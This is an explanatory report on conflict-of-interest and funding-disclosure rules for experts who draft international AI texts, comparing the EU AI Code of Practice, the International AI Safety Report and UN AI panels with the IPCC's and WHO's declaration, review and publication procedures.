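# Conflict-of-interest and funding disclosure rules for drafters of international AI texts

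## Who writes international AI texts, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Conflict-of-interest rules for expert bodies require an organisation to find out what its experts own, who pays them and whom they work for, and then to decide whether any of that should keep an expert off a task. Organisations that turn research into advice for governments have had such rules for years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, approved its policy in 2011, and the World Health Organization (WHO) requires every expert it engages to declare their interests. Since 2023, the EU, the UK and the United Nations have each brought in outside experts to write or advise on documents about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of these experts work at universities or non-profit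 institutes, but some work, or used to work, at companies that build the models.

An expert who works on an international AI text is either a drafter, who writes it or decides its content, or an adviser, who comments on it or advises the people who use it. The difference matters for any rule on interests because a shareholding is a bigger problem when a drafter holds it than when an adviser does.

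### The texts and the bodies behind them

The text that affects companies most directly is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, ran the drafting, and in September 2024 the Commission named 13 independent experts to lead it. Three members of the European Parliament had asked the week before how the Commission was choosing the experts, and Kroet reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that they had not yet received an answer. The 13 chaired or vice-chaired four working groups and turned comments from over 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, into successive drafts. The final version was published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose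 AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), providers that sign can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved it another way. Stricter or looser wording in the Code can therefore cost or save a company money.

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) has no such legal effect. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The Safety Report synthesises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. Policymakers use it as a common evidence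 base, and it recommends no policies.

Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but most of them could only comment. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) let the chair make the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The chair therefore counts as a drafter, and so do the writers, who numbered more than 30 in 2026. The Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A panel member who still disagrees at the end can ask for a footnote or an appendix.

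The United Nations has convened experts twice. Its Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, each serving in a personal capacity. They were to recommend how the world should govern AI, and their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments. A United Nations list of the members includes serving executives of AI companies, such as Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft.

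The General Assembly took up both proposals in August 2025. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and, in February 2026, appointed 40 members for three-year terms. They set no rules, but write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and present it to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Here too, some members work in the industry, including at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

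The EU Scientific Panel is the newest of these bodies and the closest to enforcement. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office and national authorities on how to classify general-purpose models, how to evaluate them and which risks to look for. A majority of the panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a "qualified alert", which may have consequences for the company behind it. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. The AI Office makes the decisions, but the panel's advice can single out one company, which the Safety Report seldom does.

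### Conflict, potential conflict and bias

An expert has a conflict of interest when an interest could impair the expert's objectivity in a task or give someone an unfair advantage. Suppose a vice-chair of a Code working group still holds shares in an AI developer from an old job, and the group is deciding how often providers must test their most advanced models. A laxer schedule could raise the value of the shares, so the vice-chair has a conflict whether or not the shares would influence their judgment. When the IPCC (2024) assesses conflicts, it expressly disregards a person's character and ability to stay objective despite the interest.

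A potential conflict of interest exists when circumstances could lead a reasonable person to question an expert's objectivity, whether or not anything has impaired it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that, on the day the Assembly appointed the UN Panel, Ukraine's representative objected to the expert nominated by Russia. The representative cited close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and spoke of "a potential conflict of interest". The only Russian on the panel, Andrei Neznamov, works on AI as a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine did not allege that the expert had acted with bias, and the definition does not require this. Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not a neutral observer, which is a good reason to base the test on a reasonable person's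 view rather than the complainant's. A reasonable person could still want to know how a member with that job will handle passages that affect the bank's AI business. The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with Ukraine abstaining.

Bias is a strongly held view from which the holder does not stand to gain personally. A computer scientist who has argued for ten years that AI systems may escape human control, with no money or job at stake, brings a bias to a chapter on loss of control. So does a colleague who has spent as long calling the idea a fantasy. The IPCC deals with bias by balancing its author teams and reserves its conflict-of-interest rules for cases of personal gain.

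The line is harder to draw for real people than for these two. Many AI policy researchers live on grants from foundations or wealthy individuals. If a researcher and their funder both worry about AI catastrophe, the researcher holds that view sincerely but also has a salary that depends on somebody sharing it. One can call this a bias or a potential conflict of interest, and that choice determines whether the tie should be disclosed.

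Readers of a report cannot inspect the drafters' motives, so they must judge the drafters by their circumstances. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers the study panels of the world's science academies, starts from the problem that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report even when the panel was fully competent.

### Declaring, reviewing, managing, publishing

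Handling experts' interests takes four steps, and an organisation can do one carefully while neglecting the others. First, experts fill in a form, the declaration of interests, listing the jobs, funding, investments and other ties relevant to the task. What they must list depends on the form's look-back period, which is how far back the declaration must go. With a look-back of one year, a job at an AI developer that ended two years ago does not appear.

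Then comes the review, in which someone must read the form, ask about the gaps and judge whether a tie matters for this particular task. The WHO instructs its staff that declaring an interest does not necessarily exclude an expert, but that they must assess the interests before the expert's involvement begins.

To manage a tie that matters, the organisation can ask the expert to divest (sell the shares or otherwise give up the interest), ask for recusal from the discussions or decisions that the interest touches, or exclude the expert from the work altogether. The remedy has to fit the tie. Divestment is not always possible, since a past job cannot be sold and shares in an unlisted company may have no ready buyer. Recusal suits a narrow interest, such as a patent on one method of labelling AI-generated images, because the expert can leave for that item and come back. It suits a working-group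 chair with stock in an AI developer much less well, since the chair would have to sit out most of the agenda. The IPCC can also keep an author whose conflict it cannot resolve if the author's contribution is unique, but it must then make public the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

Publishing means letting outsiders see what the experts declared, what the organisation did about it, or both. Practice varies a great deal. The IPCC treats its forms as confidential, while the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) puts the declarations of EU Scientific Panel members on a public website. When judging a past text, it matters that this step is separate from the other three. Even if no declaration turns up in a search, the expert may have filled in a form, and a reviewer may have acted on it. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and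 assume that a declaration was published. The United Nations' *FAQ* says UN Panel members must disclose all interests that could create a conflict, which a reader could easily take to mean public disclosure, but giving a form to the secretariat would also satisfy that wording.

### How few people do this work

The bodies draw on many of the same people. Eight of the 13 people named in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* also appear in the membership and contributor lists of the other bodies.

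| Expert | The Code | Safety Report | UN Advisory Body | UN Panel | EU Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical risk mitigation | Chair | – | Co-chair | Member |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, company governance | Senior adviser | Member | – | – |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | Lead writer (2024, 2025); adviser to the chair (2026) | – | – | – |
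| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency | Advisory panel, for Spain | – | – | – |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | Writer | – | – | – |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, company governance | Informal reviewer (2026) | – | – | Member |
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | – | – | – | Member |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, copyright | – | – | – | Member |

Bengio has a seat in four of the five. Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, was lead writer of Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) and his *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Between the two reports, Privitera served as vice-chair in Bengio's working group on the Code. Oliver directs ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford. None of these three sits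 on the UN Panel.

Four more members of the UN Panel have worked on the Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee to the advisory panel. The European Commission's list for the EU Scientific Panel includes Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix, who both helped write the report's 2026 edition. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, sat on the High-level Advisory Body and the Safety Report's advisory panel, and now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

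The application figures suggest that a fair number of other people could do this work. Over 2,600 people applied for the UN Panel's 40 seats, and the High-level Advisory Body chose its 39 members from over 2,000 nominations. Many of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and for some subjects, such as testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, probably few people outside the companies have hands-on experience. Still, with 65 applicants for each Panel seat, some of the overlap must come from a preference for familiar names.

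Because of this overlap, if Bengio, for example, had a relevant interest, it would affect four bodies at once and would have to be caught by four different procedures. A government might also treat agreement between the Safety Report and the UN Panel as independent confirmation, though the same person chairs one and co-chairs the other. Four people who led work on the Code now advise the office that enforces the Act, and that office may have to judge whether a company has followed the Code. These advisers could defend the text they wrote without gaining financially, so most of what could go wrong there is better described as bias. But the IPCC does see a risk in a related arrangement, and tells its authors to avoid approving, on behalf of a government, a text they helped prepare.

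If every past job, grant and consulting fee disqualified an expert, the organisers of the next text would lose many of the people who know the subject best, especially on topics with few experts. But a narrower rule can still leave enough candidates. The EU bars members of its Scientific Panel from being employees of AI providers, or having contracts with them that could affect their independence, while they serve, and the Commission still filled all 60 seats. That bar covers only current ties and applies to advisers. It is much less certain that a body of drafters could extend it to past employment or grants. The UN, by contrast, appointed people who work at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so it has to rely on those members declaring their interests, on somebody reviewing the declarations, and on recusal where the panel's report touches their employers.

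## How the IPCC collects and reviews declarations

The IPCC has three Working Groups, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and its mitigation, and a Task Force on methods for counting national greenhouse gas emissions. Governments elect a Bureau of experts to lead each of them, and the Bureaux choose the authors. Because the authors are volunteers who can decline, disclosure rules have to identify important conflicts of interest without discouraging the people who must fill in the form.

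### One lead author, from nomination to appeal

Suppose a government nominates an engineer as a lead author for a chapter on industrial emissions. She works at a public university and owns shares in a company that builds carbon capture plants. The Working Group Bureau compares her with the other nominees. In June 2025, Working Group I was choosing authors for the Seventh Assessment Report and wanted to consult the other groups about people nominated to more than one group (IPCC, 2025).

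Under the IPCC's policy, last amended in August 2024, the Bureau must ask the engineer for a declaration before it appoints her. She sends the form to the group's Technical Support Unit, the staff office that runs the group's daily work, and cannot start writing until the Bureau has evaluated it. If the Bureau is concerned about her shares, it should talk to her and, where appropriate, to the government that nominated her, and look for a way to resolve the conflict. She could sell the shares or recuse herself from discussions of carbon capture. If nothing resolves the conflict, she cannot take part unless she qualifies for a narrow exception.

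The Bureau can also refer a difficult case to the Conflict of Interest Committee. The engineer can ask the committee to review a decision against her, and if it finds a conflict that she cannot resolve, she can appeal to the full IPCC Bureau. The full Bureau considers appeals at its next session, and the decision binds her in the meantime. One session was planned for 2 July 2025 and the next was held in late February 2026, so an author who appealed just after the July session could lose almost eight months of drafting.

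If the Bureau clears her, she must report changes every year, and her signed declaration commits her to reporting any change promptly. The Working Group Bureau reviews these changes the same way it reviewed her original form and sends the committee an annual report. The committee reports to the Panel, the assembly of member governments.

The people who judge the engineer are involved in the IPCC's work. Her Working Group Bureau picked her, so it has a reason to want her cleared. The committee consists of the IPCC's elected leaders (the Chair, the Vice-Chairs and the Working Group co-chairs) and two legal experts from its parent organisations, the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization. The elected leaders also sit on the IPCC Bureau, which hears appeals against the committee's decisions, and the procedures require them to step aside only when the case is about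 them.

The IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011) proposed a more independent committee of five conflict-of-interest specialists appointed by the parent organisations. Governments chose a committee of elected leaders instead and added a separate Expert Advisory Group of three outsiders. The current procedures no longer mention the advisory group, which leaves the committee's two legal experts as the only members from outside the leadership.

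### Who has to declare

The policy covers the IPCC's Chair, Vice-Chairs and other Bureau members, lead authors, the coordinating lead authors who run each chapter, review editors, and professional staff at the Technical Support Units. Review editors check that authors have dealt with reviewers' comments, but do not write chapters. Secretariat staff instead follow the ethics rules of the IPCC's parent organisations.

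Contributing authors, who supply a passage or a figure at a lead author's request, do not have to declare anything. The Task Group left them out because they have no decisive role in the drafting. The policy does not name outside reviewers either. The IPCC therefore roughly separates drafters from advisers. Everyone in the first group fills in the same form, though the IPCC expects those who review the forms to be stricter with people in higher office.

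The list also omits government delegates, although they approve each report's summary line by line. *Patent-holders on expert committees* (Thorstensen, 2015) gives an example that helps to explain why. Eric represents his bank on a public committee and has no conflict when he defends its interests, because everyone knows that this is his job. Elliott, a professor chosen for his expertise, secretly owns a million euros' worth of shares in the same bank. He has a conflict even if he and Eric agree on every point. By the same reasoning, a delegate who argues for her country's oil industry is doing what her government sent her to do, but a lead author who did so because she owned oil shares would be misusing her position.

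### What the form covers

The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* has thirteen questions under nine headings.

| Heading | What the author must declare |
|---|---|
| Appointments and activity | Positions in, or professional or business relationships with, other climate bodies, such as the UN climate convention |
| Employment and consulting | Pay from a company or other organisation with an interest in the subject |
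| Research support | Grants, fees, sponsorship, equipment, assistants or paid travel from such an organisation |
| Investment interests | Shares, bonds, options, ownership or board seats in a company with an interest in the subject |
| Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, commercial copyrights or proprietary knowledge that the IPCC's work might affect |
| Public statements and positions | Expert opinion or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process |
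| Non-financial interests | Editorial, government, advisory or board roles that outsiders could see as a conflict |
| Financial interests | Any other financial interest that outsiders could see as a conflict |
| Additional information | Competitive advantage from the IPCC's work; possible harm to the interests of family, colleagues or department; who pays for travel; speaking fees; anything else that might seem to affect objectivity |

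The engineer must list her shares under investments, however few she owns. Under the guidance in an earlier version of the form, interests below US$10,000 were not normally significant, but the current form has no such minimum. She can leave out pension funds and other diversified investments that she does not control. The research support heading covers any organisation with an interest in the subject, so grants from foundations can count as well as those from companies.

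The guidance note tells authors to disclose when in doubt and to give enough detail for the IPCC to form a view. It also says that answering "yes" does not necessarily mean they have a conflict or will lose their place.

In August 2024, governments disagreed over changes to the form, the only part of the policy under discussion. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on UN environmental meetings, records that Saudi Arabia called the committee's edits unnecessary and sometimes confusing, and complained that the employment section mixed commercial appointments with other kinds. The United States objected to the words "governmental or non-governmental" in the same section. Germany supported the edits, saying that the form served transparency and did not affect anyone's participation. The committee offered to restore the old wording where Saudi Arabia and the United States had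 objected, and the Panel then adopted a revised form.

### Three choices in the policy

Paragraph 14 limits the policy to current interests. A pending job application counts, but the mere possibility of applying for a job does not. Shares kept from a former job are a current interest and must be declared. The policy excludes past interests only if they "have expired, no longer exist, and cannot reasonably affect current behavior". Read literally, it therefore covers an old tie that could still affect an author's behaviour. But nearly every question on the form is in the present tense, so an author could answer all of them truthfully without mentioning a job she left last month. Only the final question, on any other aspect of her "background or present circumstances", might prompt her to mention it. The IPCC took its focus on current interests from the US National Academy of Sciences, although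 it knew that the WHO asked for four years of past employment and research support.

The policy also requires a gain, but it describes that gain in two ways. Under the broad definition in paragraph 11, an unfair advantage for any person or organisation is enough. Paragraph 12, which distinguishes conflict from bias, says a conflict exists where someone "could secure a direct and material gain" through the outcome of an IPCC report. The same author could therefore have a conflict under one paragraph and not the other. For example, a lead author might work for an environmental campaign group and draw the same salary whatever the chapter concludes. A reviewer could find a conflict under paragraph 11 because the author's job gives the group an unfair advantage, but under paragraph 12 the author has only a bias.

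If the campaigner's position is a bias, the IPCC's remedy is a balanced team. The US National Academy of Sciences also relies on balance, but it can exclude people so committed to one view that they will not consider contrary evidence. The IPCC's policy has no such provision. The campaigner must still declare the job as a potential conflict, and a reviewer who applies the gain test can then clear them.

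The forms are confidential. The Secretariat archives them with the committee's records on individual cases, and destroys both five years after the end of the assessment cycle in which the person contributed. The sixth cycle ended in 2023, so its forms are due for destruction in 2028. The guidance note advises authors to keep a copy, which may be the only evidence that they declared a tie after the originals are destroyed.

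The policy requires publication of a conflict only under the exception for authors who make a unique contribution (Annex A, paragraph 6). The IPCC may use this exception only in exceptional circumstances, and only if it can manage the conflict so that it does not harm the report. The Working Group Bureau refers the case to the committee, which decides and then publishes the conflict and its reasons.

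The model for this exception again came from the US National Academy of Sciences, which could appoint someone with a conflict if nobody else had comparable qualities. The Task Group recognised that it might be impossible to prove that nobody else in the world did. It expected the exception to let business representatives go on contributing, but the committee's reports for 2012–2015 and early 2026 do not mention any use of it. Some industry employees have surely been authors in that time, so the Bureaux presumably decided that their jobs were not a conflict or that they had resolved the conflict. Outsiders cannot find out which, because the forms are confidential.

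### How the rule came about

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for over twenty years. After hackers published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in November 2009, the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, reviewed how the IPCC worked. According to Thorstensen, one of the Council's concerns was the IPCC Chair's alleged work for an energy company. The Council's August 2010 report recommended a "rigorous" conflict-of-interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing IPCC reports. It suggested considering, among other things, how far an author would be reviewing their own work or their employer's.

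Two Working Groups set up their own procedures before the Panel acted. In October 2010 the co-chairs of Working Group I published guidance that listed specific conflicts, such as a lead author sitting on the board of an advocacy group or issuing a press release that prejudges the assessment. Working Group II was so concerned about confidentiality that it had people disclose their interests in private conversation instead of on a form.

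The Panel adopted the common policy at its session of 10–13 May 2011 in Abu Dhabi, and the procedures and form that November in Kampala, according to the IPCC (2011). The policy is less strict than Working Group I's guidance because it requires people to disclose a seat on an advocacy group's board but does not necessarily treat the seat as a conflict. It also has no rule about authors who assess their own work.

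In June 2011, critics objected that Sven Teske, a Greenpeace employee, had helped assess his own work as a lead author of the IPCC's special report on renewable energy. His chapter examined four energy scenarios in detail, including the most optimistic, which he had co-written for Greenpeace. The IPCC's press release had opened with that scenario's result, that renewables could meet close to 80 per cent of the world's energy supply by mid-century. Steve McIntyre, a Canadian blogger and long-standing critic of the IPCC, pointed out the connection when the full report appeared. Some supporters of climate action, including the British writer Mark Lynas, were just as critical. The report's defenders replied that the scenario had been peer reviewed and that Teske was one author among many.

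The Panel had adopted the text of the IPCC's policy a month before this dispute, so the dispute can only have influenced the procedures and the form, though people sometimes describe it as the policy's origin. Working Group III, which produced the renewables report, was the only group still designing its interim rules in May 2011, and the new policy did not apply to finished reports.

Under today's policy, Teske would have to declare his employer, so the Bureau would know about it before he started. But the report's list of authors already named Greenpeace. The Bureau could still treat the job as a bias rather than a conflict of interest, as it could for any campaigner on a fixed salary, and the policy would not require Teske to step aside when his own scenario was discussed. Recusal from that discussion would have answered most of the criticism.

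### What the committee has found

The committee first met in March 2012. By June, every member of the IPCC and Task Force Bureaux had submitted a form, and some committee members were complaining that the forms contained little information. On 1 March 2013 the committee reviewed all 45 forms and found no conflict of interest. It asked one Bureau member for more detail and later cleared that person too. The IPCC (2016) reported these results in a review for its member governments.

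The committee was most concerned about ties to governments. Some of the people leading the assessments also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations, which use the IPCC's findings. In 2013 the committee advised members to keep the two roles strictly separate, and asked the Secretariat to seat the IPCC's leaders away from their national delegations when governments approved reports. In 2014 it found that one co-chair had no conflict, but advised her to keep her distance from negotiations on subjects she handled for the IPCC. The review therefore had some effect, even though the official count of conflicts stayed at zero. The Expert Advisory Group recommended that Bureau members disclose their links to other climate bodies, and the current form begins with a question about those links.

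Complaints about the lack of detail in the forms became pressing before the Bureau elections of October 2015. The form then had only three questions, and many candidates had ticked "No" for all three. The committee's chair wrote to governments in June asking for fuller answers, and the Secretariat wrote to the candidates in September. Eventually 87 candidates submitted forms, many with more detail. Where a form still had too little, the committee read the candidate's CV and made its own assessment, but noted that the process was not supposed to work this way.

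Some members of the committee that reviewed the forms were themselves running for office. The Expert Advisory Group advised that they should not review their rivals' forms, and the committee agreed.

In 2016 the IPCC concluded that the committee had done its job but had judged conflicts "on the basis of very limited information". The longer form is the main remedy. It is hard to tell whether it has produced better answers, because later reports contain so little detail. The Panel considered one of these reports in October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). In the next report, the IPCC (2026) states that the committee met on 26 February 2026, reviewed the Working Groups' annual reports and 46 updated forms from Bureau members, and found everything in order and no conflict. The IPCC does not give the number of authors who declared an interest, sold an investment or recused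 themselves.

To estimate from outside the IPCC how common patent interests were, Thorstensen searched patent databases for the names of 650 authors, editors and reviewers from several IPCC reports and an expert meeting. He looked for climate-related patents that they had applied for before publication. On the 2005 special report on carbon capture and storage, 19.3 per cent of contributors held such patents. The share was almost as high among academics (25 per cent) as among people from business (26.9 per cent). The academics' patents matter because readers expect a professor to be neutral, whereas they can allow for a company's name in the author list.

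Thorstensen expressly does not claim that any of these people had an actual conflict. A patent on one industrial process may have no bearing on the chapter its inventor worked on, and the income may go to the university. The 2005 report came out six years before the policy, so his figure is not evidence that the policy failed. He points out that senior researchers tend to hold more patents, so a ban on patent-holders would exclude some of the best-qualified people. The study does show that holding patents, an interest the form now covers, was common in at least one group of authors. A committee that repeatedly finds no conflicts is more credible if it can show how it handled such cases.

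### Should the forms stay confidential?

The InterAcademy Council itself suggested confidential forms, and there are good arguments for them. An author must declare a pending job application, and may not want her present employer to read about it. The form also covers relatives and colleagues who did not volunteer. Climate scientists had just seen their colleagues' private emails published, and had reason to expect hostile readers. Experts may disclose more, and be more willing to serve, if they know that only a reviewer will see the form.

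The committee's experience weakens the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. Its forms were confidential from the start, and candidates still ticked "No" three times. They might have disclosed even less on public forms, which cannot be tested, but confidentiality alone clearly did not produce full answers. It also leaves outsiders to do their own research, as Thorstensen did with patents. When a critic finds a tie first, the public hears about it as a scandal, and the IPCC can only reply that someone reviewed a form.

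Publishing declarations also has weaknesses. Thorstensen cites work by Lisa Cosgrove and Sheldon Krimsky on the people who wrote the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, who had many financial ties to drug companies. Cosgrove and Krimsky warn that people may treat a disclosed conflict as a solved one, and that long lists of ties can make the important ones hard to notice. These risks are a reason to keep reviewing and managing interests after publishing them, rather than to keep them secret.

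An organisation can also publish its decisions while keeping the forms private. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reports to governments on potential conflicts among candidates for its technical expert groups and how it managed them, including when it did not select the expert. The IPCC could similarly report each year how many authors declared each kind of interest and how many of them sold it, recused themselves or left.

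## How the WHO screens experts and publishes their interests

The WHO, like the IPCC, keeps its experts' disclosure forms confidential, but each guideline includes a summary of what the experts who worked on it declared. These guidelines recommend treatments and health policies to governments and doctors, so a single sentence can be worth a lot of money to a drug company.

### What experts must declare

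Anyone who advises the WHO in a personal capacity, including unpaid volunteers and peer reviewers, must fill in the declaration of interests form, but people who attend as representatives of a government or company do not have to. For guidelines, the WHO normally excludes employees of interested companies altogether. They may supply information if the WHO cannot write a valid guideline without it, but they cannot attend the meetings that settle the recommendations.

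The figures below come from the form that the WHO issued in September 2014. A later version, WHO (2020), opens with the same instructions.

| Interest related to the subject of the work | Look-back period | Minimum amount |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and consulting | 4 years | None |
| Research funding, to the expert or their research unit | 4 years | None |
| Non-monetary research support, such as equipment or travel | 4 years | Over US$1,000 overall |
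| Shares, options and other business interests | Current only | Over US$5,000 |
| Patents, copyrights and proprietary know-how | Current only | None |
| Expert testimony, or an office in which the expert defended a position | 3 years | None |
| Work for, or funding from, the tobacco industry | 4 years, whatever the subject | None |

Experts must include the interests of their partner and children. If they leave out the amount of an interest, the WHO assumes it is significant.

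Like the IPCC, the WHO limits conflicts of interest to "current" interests, but its guidelines for declarations define the word very differently, to include any interest from the four years before the work. An expert who left a drug company last month must therefore declare the job.

The WHO is also stricter about bias. An expert who leads an organisation with a fixed public position on the question under review may have to declare that role, and the WHO may have to manage it, even if the expert gains nothing personally. *Declaration and management of interests*, a chapter of the WHO's handbook for guideline development, includes people who wrote key studies among those whose participation staff should consider limiting. That provision would have covered Sven Teske, who helped assess his own Greenpeace scenario for the IPCC.

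### From the form to the printed guideline

Experts should send in the form four weeks before the meeting if possible, and no later than two weeks before. The official responsible for the meeting reads it alongside the expert's CV, since a job may appear on only one of them. If the official finds nothing significant, the WHO can send the formal invitation. Otherwise the official and the head of the unit must assess the interest in full and record their decision and reasons.

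When assessing an interest, WHO staff weigh how much it could influence the expert against how well the available safeguards would protect the work. They also consider whether someone else could do the job. They can consult the WHO's compliance and ethics office, and must do so when an expert working on a guideline declares a potential conflict. This partly makes up for a weakness in both the WHO and IPCC processes, in which the people who want an expert's help also review the expert's form.

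The WHO must also publish the names and short biographies of the people it is considering for advisory bodies that develop norms and standards, and give the public at least two weeks to comment. On 27 April 2026, for example, the WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) announced 24 proposed advisers on the origins of new pathogens and invited comments until 11 May. If someone reports a relevant tie that an expert left out, staff must raise it with the expert, have the form corrected and reassess it. The Director-General's office can waive the public notice.

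Commenters see the expert's biography but not the declaration, so they cannot tell what the expert has left out. They can only report what they know and leave staff to compare it with the declaration. The notice still lets a former colleague or a journalist raise concerns before the appointment, when the WHO can act on them much more easily.

At the start of the meeting, the chair reads out a summary of the relevant interests, and members can correct or update their declarations. Members must keep reporting changes until the WHO publishes the result.

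The published guideline must then summarise the interests and explain how staff collected and assessed them and managed any conflicts. The Guidelines Review Committee, an internal body that approves every WHO guideline, will not pass one without this information. The IPCC has no such check. The WHO's rules are not entirely consistent. The WHO promises experts on its form that the final report will include a summary of all declarations, but a 2017 section of its publications manual provides only that interests "may be disclosed" if the Director-General thinks this is in the organisation's best interests.

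### Full participation, partial exclusion and total exclusion

An expert with a minor interest can take part in everything if the WHO discloses the interest to the meeting and in the final report. If the interest affects only part of the work, staff can exclude the expert from that part. They can make the expert leave the room, or let the expert join the discussion but not help formulate the recommendation. Total exclusion is for conflicts that are too serious, or for cases where the expert could take part in so little of the agenda that attending would be pointless.

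The WHO suggests that staff choose between these options by imagining how a reasonable, well-informed "person on the street" would view the interest. If that person might conclude that the interest had tainted the work, disclosure is not enough and staff should limit or end the expert's involvement.

The WHO is also strictest with the people who have the most control over the text, and it applies this principle in much more detail than the IPCC. The chair of a guideline group must have no financial conflicts, and most of its members should have no conflicts of any kind. The team that reviews the evidence should have none either. Outside reviewers may have serious conflicts, and the WHO sometimes picks them for that reason. A group writing a guideline on sugar, for instance, might ask the soft-drink industry to comment on the draft. The group then reads the comments with the reviewer's interests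 in mind.

### One expert's ties

Suppose the WHO invites an epidemiologist to join a guideline group on influenza, which meets on 1 June 2026 and will consider whether to recommend an antiviral drug. In the first half of 2023 he earned US$12,000 as a consultant to the company that makes the drug. In 2024 the company gave his university department US$200,000 for a study led by a colleague. He also owns US$3,000 of the company's shares.

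The look-back period starts on 1 June 2022, so he must declare the consultancy. If it had ended in April 2022, he could have left it out, unless he thought it might seem to affect his objectivity, which the form's last general question covers. He must declare the grant even though he never received any of the money, because the question covers his research unit and has no minimum amount. He can leave out the shares because they are worth less than US$5,000.

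WHO staff would probably exclude the epidemiologist from part of the work. The WHO classes consultancy income above US$5,000 from one company in a calendar year as significant, and he earned more than twice that. Under its handbook, staff should also consider limiting the participation of experts who have recently consulted for an interested company, or whose institution has received research money from one. He would leave the room when the group discussed the company's drug, but could return for an item on face masks. His consultancy would also bar him from chairing the group.

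The guideline would then report something like "significant consultancy" for the named company and research support to his university. Readers would not learn whether he had earned US$12,000 or US$90,000, because the WHO publishes general descriptions or ranges instead of exact sums.

The WHO handbook lists shares above US$5,000 in the maker of a product under consideration among the conflicts that "clearly preclude" membership of the group, along with a spouse who works for the manufacturer. But the same chapter gives model summaries for staff to copy, and these contradict the list. In one, an expert with more than US$5,000 in shares of an antiviral manufacturer is excluded only from the discussion and recommendations on antivirals. In another, an expert whose wife works for a drug's manufacturer only has to leave the room while the group considers that drug. Two officials could therefore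 follow the handbook and reach different decisions about the same person.

The US$5,000 threshold is a compromise, lowered from US$10,000 in the revision described in a note by the WHO (2014). According to the handbook, no evidence supports any particular figure, and much smaller sums can influence people. The handbook also says there is no evidence that money paid to an institution influences an expert less than money paid directly, though staff are supposed to consider which of the two was paid.

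A grant from a foundation would be harder to trace. The form covers support from any organisation with an interest in the subject, including non-profits, so the epidemiologist would have to declare the grant. But the only research funding among the WHO's examples of interests it must make public is from the private sector. A guideline could omit the grant without obviously breaking the rule.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

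The WHO had a declaration form and written rules on conflicts of interest well before 2009, but they did not prevent its worst recent dispute over such conflicts, which concerned a text from 2004 and a committee from 2009.

In October 2002 the WHO brought influenza experts to Geneva to develop guidance on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. The guidance, published in 2004, said that countries considering antivirals would need to stockpile them in advance. Fred Hayden, who wrote the annex on antivirals, was receiving lecture and consultancy fees from Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other annexes, had also taken money from drug companies and had declared it in medical journals. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported, after a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau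 of Investigative Journalism, that the WHO's guidance mentioned none of these ties.

Hayden told the journalists that experts had filled out declaration forms for the 2002 meeting. The journalists asked the WHO for the forms, but the Director-General's office refused, so outsiders could not tell whether WHO staff had overlooked the payments or had known about them and decided Hayden could write the text anyway. Under rules the WHO had published in 2003, people with a conflict of interest were supposed to stay out of the work it affected.

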